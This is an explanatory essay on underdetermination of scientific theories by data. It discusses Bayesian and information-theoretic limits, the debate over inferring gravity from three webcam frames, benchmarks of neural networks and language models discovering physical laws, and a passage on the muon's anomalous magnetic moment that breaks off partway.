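# Whether more reasoning can replace experimental data in choosing between scientific theories

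## What it means for data to leave rival theories undecided

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence is compatible with two or more rival theories. Scientists meet it constantly, and they usually respond by taking another measurement. But some measurements are too expensive, others won't be possible for decades, and a few are impossible. In those cases, it matters whether a person, research group or machine that reasons better could choose between the theories using only existing data. That depends a good deal on why the data don't settle the choice.

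The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* starts with an example in which someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. They can't have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but they could have bought one orange and eight apples, two oranges and six apples, three and four, or four and two. No amount of reasoning about the bill will show which of these four purchases they made. Reasoning can still reveal things that follow from the total and the prices but that nobody knows before doing the arithmetic. For example, the oranges always cost an even number of dollars, so the number of apples must also be even, and a shop assistant who remembers handing over five apples must be mistaken.

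### Blaming an assumption and choosing a theory

Philosophers trace the subject to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science who wrote around the turn of the twentieth century. His best-known argument concerns a different problem from the one in the shopping bill. A physicist can't get a prediction from a theory alone, and has to add assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and a good deal of other physics. When the prediction fails, the physicist can deduce only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

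Duhem's example was a test of the nature of light. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. The physicist Léon Foucault compared the speeds and found that light travels faster in air. Duhem argued that this result refuted the system from which Newton's followers had derived their prediction only as a whole, so a physicist could have kept the claim that light consists of particles and changed another assumption.

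A failed prediction alone does not show whether the theory or another assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravitation and rejected the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they again kept Newton's theory and posited another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

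In the shopping bill example, no prediction has failed, but several accounts fit everything observed. Curve-fitting is the standard illustration. Infinitely many curves run through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Duhem's problem "holist" underdetermination and the problem of equally good rivals "contrastive". To do without an experiment, a reasoner has to overcome the contrastive problem. Duhem's problem also arises repeatedly, because when a measurement breaks a tie between theories, a theory's defenders can often restore the tie by adjusting the assumptions around it.

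### Ties that data will break and ties that they will not

In the 1950s astronomers had two models of an expanding universe. In the Steady State model the universe looks the same at all times, while in the Big Bang model it began hot and dense. The little data then available, mainly rough and conflicting measurements of the expansion rate, could not decide between them. The dispute ended soon after the mid-1960s, as Ferreira, Wolf and Read (2025) recount in *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology*. By then radio astronomers had counted distant sources and discovered relic radiation at about 3 kelvin, and spectroscopy had revealed a great deal of helium. These findings fit the Big Bang model and conflicted badly with the Steady State model. This was a case of transient underdetermination, in which existing data cannot decide between theories but obtainable future data would.

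The other extreme is exact empirical equivalence, where two theories assign the same probability to every possible observation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives the example of adding to Newton's mechanics either the claim that the universe as a whole is at rest or the claim that it moves at some constant velocity. Nobody could detect the difference. Many philosophers aren't troubled by this case, because a Newtonian can drop the claim about the universe's motion and lose nothing. John Norton, another philosopher of science, suspects more generally that when a short argument proves two theories equivalent, they may be the same theory written in two ways. The interpretations of quantum mechanics are harder to dismiss this way.

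Pitts (2011), in *Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory*, described a case that falls between the two. In Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. A variant by the physicist Alexandru Proca adds one term to the equations, proportional to the square of a photon mass, which gives a separate theory for every mass above zero. Each Proca theory makes different predictions from Maxwell's, so they are not notational variants. Yet however precise instruments become, the predictions of some Proca theories will be too close to those of Maxwell's theory to tell apart. Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauge and Higgs Bosons*, a summary from the Particle Data Group, put the photon's mass below 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, which is about 2 × 10⁻²⁴ of the mass of an electron. All masses below that limit remain possible,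 and a tighter limit would not rule them all out.

Maxwell's and Proca's theories make different predictions, but if the photon mass in Proca's theory is small enough, the difference is too small for any measurement to detect. Pitts calls this permanent underdetermination. The theories still differ in important ways. Proca's field has three independent components at each point in space, while Maxwell's has two. In the standard formulations, only Maxwell's theory has gauge freedom, meaning that one can rewrite its potentials in many ways without changing anything observable. A tiny photon mass is not far-fetched, since physicists long assumed that neutrinos were massless and had to abandon that assumption.

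Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, argue that permanent underdetermination should trouble even people who want only good predictions from a theory, because the rival theories predict different observations and still nobody can tell which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "permanent" differently, for underdetermination by all possible evidence. That includes exact equivalence, which Wolf and Read call "strong" underdetermination.

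### What Bayes' rule does with a tie

Bayes' rule is the part of probability theory that governs how evidence should change opinion. For two theories A and B and data D, its simplest form deals in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The prior odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, before anyone considers the data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under A divided by their probability under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of two coins, one landing heads 40% of the time and the other 60%. Each head multiplies the odds on the second coin by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the odds start even, seven heads in ten tosses raise the odds on the second coin to 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1.

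If two theories are exactly equivalent, every possible D has the same probability under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Any preference between the theories has to come from the prior odds.

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin pointed out that a theory can inherit support from a broader theory that implies it, if the broader theory has succeeded elsewhere and no such theory implies the rival. Simplicity is the other usual source of prior odds, but it is hard to define. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, reviews an old trick that reduces any theory to one hypothesis by packing all its equations into a single symbol Ξ and writing the theory as Ξ = 0. The number of hypotheses therefore depends on the notation. Scorzato proposes to measure complexity only across formulations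 whose basic quantities could be measured directly, with ordinary error bars, a test that Ξ generally fails. Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other remedy, so two careful people can still assign different prior odds to exactly equivalent theories, and no observation will resolve their disagreement.

The photon is a more interesting case because the likelihood ratio can favor one theory over its rival. Pitts assigns some probability to a mass of exactly zero and spreads the rest over the possible masses above it. Each tighter experimental limit rules out the heavier masses and scales up the probability of those that remain, including zero. If the spread is even from zero up to some maximum, an experiment that lowers the limit to a thousandth of that maximum multiplies the odds on a massless photon by a thousand. The Proca family as a whole can therefore become less probable indefinitely,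 although some of its members always survive.

Pitts doubts that this settles much in practice. Someone who started out favouring very small masses would barely change their mind. The limit also cannot fall for ever. Some physicists estimate, from the uncertainty principle and the age of the universe, that no one could measure a mass below about 10⁻⁶⁶ grams. The Particle Data Group's limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ grams, so it could fall by about fifteen more powers of ten. After that, the choice would depend on the prior odds.

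### What processing a record cannot do

Information theory sets a limit on what anyone can get from existing data. Let W be the state of the world, for instance which of two theories is true. Let X be a record, such as a photograph or a table of readings, and let Y be anything computed from X. The data-processing inequality is

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. In words, no processing of a record adds information about the world to it. The proof is short. The information that X and Y jointly hold about W is I(W; X), since Y adds nothing to the X it came from. The same joint information also equals I(W; Y) plus whatever X holds beyond Y, and that second amount cannot be negative.

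The theorem holds only when Y depends on the world solely through X. Software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a face does not meet this condition, because it also draws on thousands of other photographs, which are records too. The same goes for an expert who sees more in an X-ray than a novice does. Claims that a brilliant mind could deduce a great deal from very little data often seem plausible because they don't count background knowledge as data.

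Mutual information also does not measure how much computation is needed to extract the information. Someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a published key already has, in principle, everything needed to read it, since only one message could have produced that ciphertext. But finding that message may take more computation than all the world's computers could finish. The inequality therefore gives an upper limit on what can be learned from the data, and a real analyst may learn far less.

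### Why thinking can still change the odds

In the textbook version of Bayesian reasoning, further thought has nothing to add, because the ideal Bayesian is logically omniscient. Such a person is certain of every truth of logic and mathematics and has already done every calculation. Hacking (1967, reprinted 2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, considered a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires this person to work out the digit first, even if computing it would cost more than the prize. The statistician I. J. Good spoke of "evolving" probabilities, which change through thought alone. These could be useful in chess, where a player can see the whole position but still revises their estimate of who is winning as they analyze it. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, remarks that it should be no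 more irrational to be ignorant of the smallest prime above one million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

In science, the textbook account has the most trouble with old evidence. If everyone is already certain of a fact, the fact has probability 1 on any theory, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that the facts used in some famous arguments could then have given no support to the theories. Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had found decades before, and Einstein argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier.

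Garber answers that Mercury's orbit was already known in 1915, but Einstein's confidence rose because he had newly discovered that his equations implied it. A logically omniscient reasoner would have seen the implication on first writing down the equations, so it would have had nothing left to discover. The answer also explains why a theory built to fit a known fact earns no extra credit for fitting it, since its inventor already knew that it would.

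Probability theory has to be modified to allow for discoveries of this kind. One approach is to wait until somebody proves that hypothesis h implies evidence e, then set the probability of e given h to 1 and adjust the other probabilities to match. Garber notes that this fails in exactly the cases that caused the trouble, because when e is already known, its probability given h is already 1 and no probabilities change. Garber's own method treats "h implies e" as a statement the reasoner can be unsure of, and updates on it as on any observation. It adds one constraint, that someone certain of h and certain that h implies e must also be certain of e. Garber then proves that a reasoner can obey this constraint and all the usual laws of probability while staying unsure about essentially every such implication. The theorem does not determine how unsure one should be about a particular unfinished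 calculation.

In a hypothetical example, an experiment gives a value of 12.0 ± 0.5, with normally distributed errors. Theory A predicts 12.0. Theory B also implies a definite value, but nobody has finished the difficult calculation, and rough estimates place it between 10 and 14. Before the experiment, the two theories are equally probable.

For theory A, the probability density at the measured value is the height of the bell curve at its peak, about 0.80. For theory B, it is the curve's average height over all the predictions B might make. The area under the curve is 1 and those predictions span a range of 4, so the average is 0.25. The odds therefore favour A by 0.80/0.25, or about 3.2 to 1.

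Someone then finishes the calculation. If B predicts 13.0, the measurement is two standard errors away from the prediction, and the odds on A rise to e², about 7.4 to 1. If B predicts 12.0, the odds fall back to even. The probability of A has gone from 76% to either 88% or 50% without any new measurement.

This is consistent with the data-processing inequality. That B makes this prediction is a mathematical fact whether B is true or false, so by itself it gives no information about the world. The measurement was already relevant to B, but the reasoner could not see how without the calculation.

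A reasoner also cannot know beforehand which theory the calculation will favor. A result within about 0.76 of the measured value favors B, and a result further away favors A. The average of A's later probability over the possible results, weighted by how probable each result now looks, is exactly today's 76%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a related rule, van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which says that a person's present opinion, given what their future opinion will be, should match that future opinion.

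The figure of 3.2 depends on treating every prediction from 10 to 14 as equally probable. Such assumptions are often criticized because the result can depend on which quantity is given equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a square with a side between 1 and 4 centimetres. The chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is one in three if every length is equally probable, but one in five if every area is. Here the choice makes little difference, because spreading B's chances evenly over the logarithm or the square of the prediction still gives about 3.2. The width of the range matters far more, since a range of 8 to 16 would have put A ahead by 6.4 to 1. Vagueness about what B predicts counts against B for as long as it lasts, much as the spread over possible masses counts against Proca's photon.

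### What a reasoner can do without new data

With the data fixed, five kinds of work remain.

1. Derive a prediction that a theory always implied but nobody had calculated, as with theory B, or as with Einstein and Mercury.

2. Invent a rival. An unconceived alternative, meaning a theory that fits the present evidence but that nobody has yet thought of, gets no share of the odds until somebody writes it down. Invention alone does not break a tie, however. Wolf and Read stress that a new theory makes the list of candidates longer, and that its inventor still owes a reason for preferring it.

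3. Judge consistency and simplicity. A theory that contradicts itself is out without any measurement. Simplicity acts only on the prior odds, with all the trouble over notation that this brings.

4. Extract more from old records. The ceiling applies to the full record, and most analyses start from a summary of it. An average of a thousand readings discards any drift during the run, and a later analyst who still has the readings can recover it.

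5. Choose the next experiment. If theory B turns out to predict 13.0, the same measurement with half the error would separate the theories decisively: a second reading of 12.0, now ± 0.25, would by itself favour A by about 3,000 to 1. If B turns out to predict 12.0, no improvement to that apparatus will ever help, and the money should go towards measuring some other quantity on which A and B disagree.

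## Inferring gravity from a video of a falling apple

The best-known claim about how much a reasoner could learn from very little data comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he considered a superintelligence, a machine far more able than any human, that updates its opinions by Bayes' rule. He wrote that if it watched a falling apple through a webcam, it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might consider Newton's theory more likely, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". One frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass.

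Fifteen years later, titotal (2023), a pseudonymous blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, argued in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* that the claim is wrong or at least misleading. The dispute is useful because the data are so few that anyone can estimate what information they contain.

### The message in the stars

Yudkowsky makes the argument through a short story. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, astronomers see stars brighten and dim, one per second, for about a month and a half. That makes 4,194,304 bits, which fall naturally into a grid of 512 by 256 cells. After years of analysis, researchers have two leading theories. One treats the grid as a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit chance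 features of the grid, researchers show gifted students the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits discredit the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and researchers have to make a major revision to their theory. From the fifth onwards, the grids look almost exactly as expected.

The senders turn out to be slow and not very bright, and they never suspect how much humanity has inferred. The moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using data efficiently. Our civilization, given ten years to study each frame of the apple, would think of general relativity. It would already have the mathematics, because Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it.

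The story's plot supports a weaker conclusion than its moral. Its brilliant characters spent ten years on the first grid but could not decide between their two theories until they saw the second.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data. On average, one more bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose theories with a share p of the probability predict a 1, and the rest predict a 0. A 1 occurs with probability p and eliminates the share 1 − p, while a 0 occurs with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. The expected loss is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A bit uncorrelated with a quantity also provides no information about it. But the limit could still be far beyond anything people have achieved. Three frames from a basic webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, contain about 22 million bits. Compression would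 reduce that number considerably, but there would still be enough bits for a great many halvings.

### Listing a theory and having reason to believe it

The claim may mean only that the machine would have general relativity on its list of possible theories, or it may mean that the machine would have some reason to think the theory true. The wording of the story fits the first, weaker reading fairly well. titotal attacks the stronger one, on which the machine would give general relativity a decent probability after seeing one frame of an apple and one of grass, and would rank Newton's law of gravity near the top after three frames of the apple. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down Newton's equations without having deduced them.

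*That Alien Message* uses Solomonoff induction as its standard of perfect reasoning. Before the webcam sends any data, this method already lists every theory that a computer could run, so listing a theory is no achievement for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

### Solomonoff induction

In the early 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every computer program as a theory of the data. Programs whose output matches the observations survive, and the others drop out. The prior probability of a theory depends on L, the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it:

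prior weight ≈ 2^(−L)

This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of a longer one. The formula quantifies the old advice to prefer simple theories, since each extra bit halves a theory's prior odds.

Suppose one theory needs a program 200 bits longer than its rival's, which is the length of 25 characters of ordinary text. The prior odds against the longer theory are then 2^200 to 1, or about 1.6 × 10^60 to 1, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 2^200 in its favour to bring the odds level. Each bit that the longer theory correctly predicts with certainty, and to which the shorter one gives a 50% chance, doubles the odds in favour of the longer theory, so 200 such bits are enough. A photograph has millions of bits, but only those that the two theories predict differently affect the odds.

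Nobody can carry out Solomonoff induction. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces some data, one would have to know that no shorter program ever will. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. More computing time gives a better approximation, but nobody can tell how close the approximation is. A physical machine therefore has to choose which theories to examine, and it does have to work to get general relativity onto the list.

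Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which one short command stands for Einstein's equations and Newton's law takes several pages. The usual defence is a theorem that program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program in one language will run in the other with an interpreter in front of it. If two theories make different predictions, enough data will eventually outweigh that number. Three frames may not be enough, because an interpreter for an ordinary programming language takes many thousands of bits, which could easily reverse a gap of 200. The trick of writing any theory as Ξ = 0 raises the same problem, and unlimited computing power does not remove it.

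### What the frames contain

titotal concedes a fair amount to the machine. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame gives the acceleration. With heights y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a time Δt between frames,

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / Δt²

At 30 frames per second, the apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first, a difference a webcam could easily show. But three frames give only a single value for the acceleration, in pixels per frame squared, with nothing to convert it into metres and seconds. Testing whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

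Newton's law of gravity covers far more than this. Under it, every mass attracts every other with a force proportional to both masses and to the inverse square of the distance between them. titotal imagines two apples in view, each of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart. The force between them is Gm²/r², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. The post leaves out this division and gives 2 × 10⁻¹², which is too small by a factor of more than ten, and this error affects its other figures. Alone in a vacuum, the apples would collide after about 1.2 days, not the five given in the post. In ten seconds, each would move about 13 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), not one.

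The conclusion still holds by a wide margin after the correction. If a pixel covers a millimetre, 13 ångströms is about a millionth of a pixel. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction.

The webcam shows two apples falling side by side without approaching each other. titotal argues that, to someone who knows nothing of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract. That goes a little too far, because the frames rule out only an attraction strong enough to see. But they don't support the idea either, and to explain the fall, anyone defending it has to assume an unseen body roughly 10^25 times as heavy as an apple, with its centre thousands of kilometres away. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls everything down equally, or that the camera is aboard an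 accelerating spaceship.

The frames also don't show how gravity changes with distance. The Earth's pull weakens by only about three parts in ten million for each metre of height. Even a viewer who somehow measured this could not deduce the inverse-square law from it, because an inverse-cube law would give the same figure if the Earth's centre were about 9,600 kilometres away instead of 6,400.

General relativity is even harder to infer. At the Earth's surface, its corrections to Newton are of order GM/(rc²), or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where M and r are the Earth's mass and radius and c is the speed of light. Suppose, generously, that each frame yields the acceleration to one part in a thousand, with independent errors. Averaging N frames divides the error by √N, so reducing it to the size of the correction takes (10⁻³ / 7 × 10⁻¹⁰)², or about 2 × 10¹² frames. At 30 frames per second, that is more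 than 2,000 years of video. To overcome a handicap of 200 bits, the correction would have to be about 17 times the error, which would require roughly 600,000 years of video.

Even that much video would probably not help, because the viewer has no independent knowledge of how strong gravity is at that spot. The relativistic correction makes the apple accelerate very slightly more, which a Newtonian would account for by assuming that local gravity is very slightly stronger. Astronomers could tell the two theories apart because they had other things to measure, such as Mercury's orbit and starlight passing close to the Sun.

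titotal also reveals that both pictures in the post, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so nobody could validly deduce either theory from the pictures alone. This shows only that the frames do not prove a law of gravity. They might still make one more probable, and for that question the calculations above matter more.

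### Replies in defence of the claim

The best of the readers' replies to the post is about simplicity. An inverse-square attraction between apples would fit Newton's and Einstein's theories equally well, so the choice between them would depend on their prior odds, and it is not obvious that Newton's can be written as the shorter program. To a mind as familiar with curved geometry as people are with flat geometry, Einstein's field equations are one short line. Newton's theory is far easier to calculate with, but Solomonoff's prior depends only on a program's length, not its running time.

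This argument is a good answer to titotal's statement that the machine would have "absolutely no reason to consider general relativity at all". If the two theories are about equally short, both belong near the top of the list. But the argument assumes the machine has already found an inverse-square attraction, which the frames do not show. The reader who made the argument declined to defend the claim about three frames.

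Other readers looked for evidence in how a real photograph records light reflecting from an apple, bending in drops of water and separating into colours at the edge of a lens. One reader suggested that a machine could work from such effects to Maxwell's equations, and from there to relativity. Physicists reached those equations through experiments on electricity and magnetism, which a machine with only a webcam cannot perform. A webcam also reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, measured through filters that the machine has no information about. This would lose the fine dark lines in sunlight that might hint at atomic physics.

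A more ambitious reply is that the existence of apples and cameras is itself evidence. Most conceivable laws of physics would produce neither, so a reasoner able to simulate every simple universe could discard most of them at once. The example of a computer-generated apple only partly answers this, because somebody modelled it on real apples. But nobody knows how to run these simulations or how many universes would remain. A program that reproduces the frames must also describe the camera, the planet and the lighting, and one reader thought this description would be far longer than the laws themselves. An ideal reasoner might therefore accept clumsier laws, such as a crude rule about how red patches move down a screen, if they made the description of the scene shorter.

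The claim is therefore true, but nearly trivial, if it means only that an unlimited reasoner would include general relativity among the theories it considers. Nobody has identified anything in the three frames that would give such a reasoner a reason to believe the theory, as a stronger reading of the claim requires.

### Neural networks trained on orbits

No experiment can test a superintelligence, but researchers have tested what existing systems learn from moving objects. Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on 10 million simulated solar systems (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). The network had 109 million adjustable parameters and started with no knowledge of physics. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect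 fit.

Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the network had learned Newton's law. They trained it further to output the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a simple formula that matched its outputs. Since a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, they also supplied two true force values from each test orbit, so that only the distance was left to vary. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so distance had no effect. When the same search was applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. Many internal rules can produce the same orbits, and training the network to predict accurately had not led it to Newton's.

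Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the design of the network. The Harvard and MIT team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network first had to learn which labels were neighbours in space, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only two, they could read the force from its internal activity almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it received 100, that figure fell to about 0.9, and the network instead encoded the shape and size of the whole ellipse (R² of about 0.998), fitting ellipses as Kepler did without representing the force that produces them.

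The orbits were the same in both cases, so the difference came from a restriction the researchers chose because they knew Newton's law needs only the two latest positions. This restriction worked as a prior, rather like the choice of language in Solomonoff induction. Accuracy would have been a poor guide, since the network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions. The test was also easier than the original in one respect, because every simulated star had the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied it. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the third, so a network limited to two could not have succeeded on the earlier data.

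### Language models in worlds with different laws

Large language models have read many physics textbooks, so asking them to discover Newton's laws would show little about their ability to infer laws from data. Researchers instead test them in simulated worlds with invented laws. The models can usually run their own experiments in these worlds, which the machine behind the webcam could not do.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 such worlds, some with invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that vary with time. A model releases test particles, receives slightly noisy records of their paths, and after several rounds submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. To pass, the program's error must be below 10% and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 on an expert's marking scheme. The best of 11 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus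 4.7, passed in 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted the paths more accurately but passed in fewer worlds, 21.7% on one attempt and 36.4% within five. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then only adjusted the constants.

In another version, the computer placed the test particles at random. Both leading models did better when they chose the positions themselves, so part of their success came from choosing what to observe. Most failures came from too little experimenting. For example, in one world where the force changed over time, a model never sampled enough moments to detect the change.

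Prior knowledge can also lead to wrong predictions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) described three worlds in everyday words and asked three models to infer the rules and make predictions. In the hardest world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second, so a spring that starts out swinging 10 centimetres swings 3.7 after 100 seconds. Of 60 numerical predictions, none had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The most common mistake was to assume that energy shrinks by 1% per second. Energy is proportional to the square of the swing, so the spring would then still swing about 6.1 centimetres after 100 seconds.

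None of the 15 trials in this world passed, compared with 6 of 15 in each of the other two. But Zhang marked strictly. In a world where force is proportional to speed, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five trials, yet Zhang failed three of them because the rules were redundant or badly organized.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) placed 12 models in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them only to explore. Fourteen of the 15 rooms had one altered law. In one, heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another, gravity rises and falls by 30% in a regular cycle. Three frames of a single falling ball would not reveal either change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with adequate experiments in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.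 Claude Opus 5 also named the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports met the standard of evidence. The judge was another OpenAI model, which may have affected the comparison.

GPT-6 Astra's rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it that the laws might be unusual and gave it a clue. The rate fell to 4.8% when they stopped the model from building instruments. Raising the turn limit from 100 to 500 made no useful difference, because the model usually stopped after about 40 turns.

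In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Two rules fitted this: either the balls swapped colours, or each flipped to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra then made two red balls collide. Both would stay red if balls swapped colours, and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping. More thought about the first two collisions could at most have given a reason to prefer one rule, but it took thought to see that a collision between two red balls would settle the question.

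## The muon's magnetism: a calculation that removed a conflict

Better reasoning made a great deal of difference in the case of the muon, unlike that of the falling apple, where the video contains too little information for it to help much. For about twenty years, measurements of this particle's magnetism appeared to conflict with physicists' best theory, a possible sign of unknown particles. The conflict went away mainly because physicists found a new way to compute what the theory predicts, while the measured value hardly changed.

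The muon resembles the electron but is about 207 times heavier, and it decays in about two millionths of a second. Both particles spin, and both act as tiny magnets. The strength of the magnet is

μ = g (q / 2m) S

where q is the particle's charge, m its mass and S its spin. Paul Dirac's theory of the electron gave g a value of exactly 2. In the 1940s, experiments found a slightly larger value for the electron, and Julian Schwinger traced the excess to virtual particles, which appear briefly around the electron and interact with it. Physicists describe the excess by the anomalous magnetic moment, a = (g − 2)/2. For the muon it is about 0.00116592.

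Every kind of particle that can interact with the muon contributes to this number, including undiscovered ones. The Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, predicts the total. If a precise measurement gives a different total, something is missing from the theory.

The muon is particularly useful for finding signs of new particles. In most theories, a new particle of mass M changes a lepton's anomalous moment by an amount proportional to m²/M², where m is the lepton's mass. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the muon about 43,000 times more sensitive than the electron. That more than makes up for the electron measurements being about a thousand times more precise.

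### Measuring the wobble

Aguillard and colleagues ran their experiment at Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. They sent muons with aligned spins into a ring-shaped magnet, where each muon circles at one frequency while its spin axis turns at a slightly higher one. If g were exactly 2, the two frequencies would be equal. In the simplest case, they differ by

ω = a (q/m) B

where B is the strength of the magnetic field. Each muon decays into a positron, the electron's antiparticle, and the positron's energy depends on which way the muon's spin was pointing. The number of high-energy positrons therefore rises and falls at the frequency ω. The team measured the field using protons in water, whose spins also turn at a rate proportional to B, so the result depends mainly on a ratio of two frequencies.

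An earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had reached a precision of 540 parts per billion. Fermilab's 2021 and 2023 results confirmed the Brookhaven measurement, and Fermilab's final result, announced in June 2025, reached 127 parts per billion. The average of the two experiments is 116 592 071.5(14.5) × 10⁻¹¹, where the brackets give the uncertainty in the last digits. The figures below are in units of 10⁻¹¹.

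### Where the prediction is uncertain

The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, publishes a consensus prediction of the muon's magnetism. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest prediction, which is the sum of four parts.

| Part of the prediction | Contribution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
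| Electromagnetism | 116 584 718.8 | 0.2 |
| Weak force | 154.4 | 0.4 |
| Hadronic vacuum polarization | 7045 | 61 |
| Hadronic light-by-light scattering | 115.5 | 9.9 |
| Total | 116 592 033 | 62 |

The electromagnetic part is a series in powers of α/π, where α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137. Each power is about 430 times smaller than the one before. Schwinger's first term, α/2π, gives 99.6% of the anomalous moment. Jegerlehner (2026), in *Lepton Magnetic Moments*, lists the five terms that physicists have computed. The fifth, about 750 × (α/π)⁵, adds 5 units, roughly a third of the experimental uncertainty.

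This method fails for the strong force, which binds quarks into particles called hadrons, such as protons and pions. At low energies the force is so strong that later terms in the series do not shrink. The strong force affects the prediction in two ways. In vacuum polarization, a photon near the muon turns briefly into quarks and antiquarks and then back into a photon. In light-by-light scattering, several photons interact through quarks. Together these effects make up only 0.006% of the anomalous moment but cause almost all of the uncertainty in its predicted value. Independent errors add as squares, and vacuum polarization accounts for about 97% of the squared uncertainty.

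### Feeding in data, or computing from the theory

The older way to find the vacuum polarization uses measurements from particle colliders. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they can produce a photon that turns into hadrons. This is the same transition that takes place near the muon, and a formula connects the two:

a(hadronic) = (α m / 3π)² ∫ K(s) R(s) / s² ds

Here s is the square of the collision energy, R(s) is the measured rate of producing hadrons relative to a standard electromagnetic rate, and K(s) is a known, slowly varying function. Dividing by s² gives most of the weight to low energies, where the usual product is a pair of pions. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) reports that pion pairs supply 73% of the total. A 1% error in the pion-pair rate therefore shifts the prediction by about 50 units, more than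 three times the uncertainty of the muon measurement.

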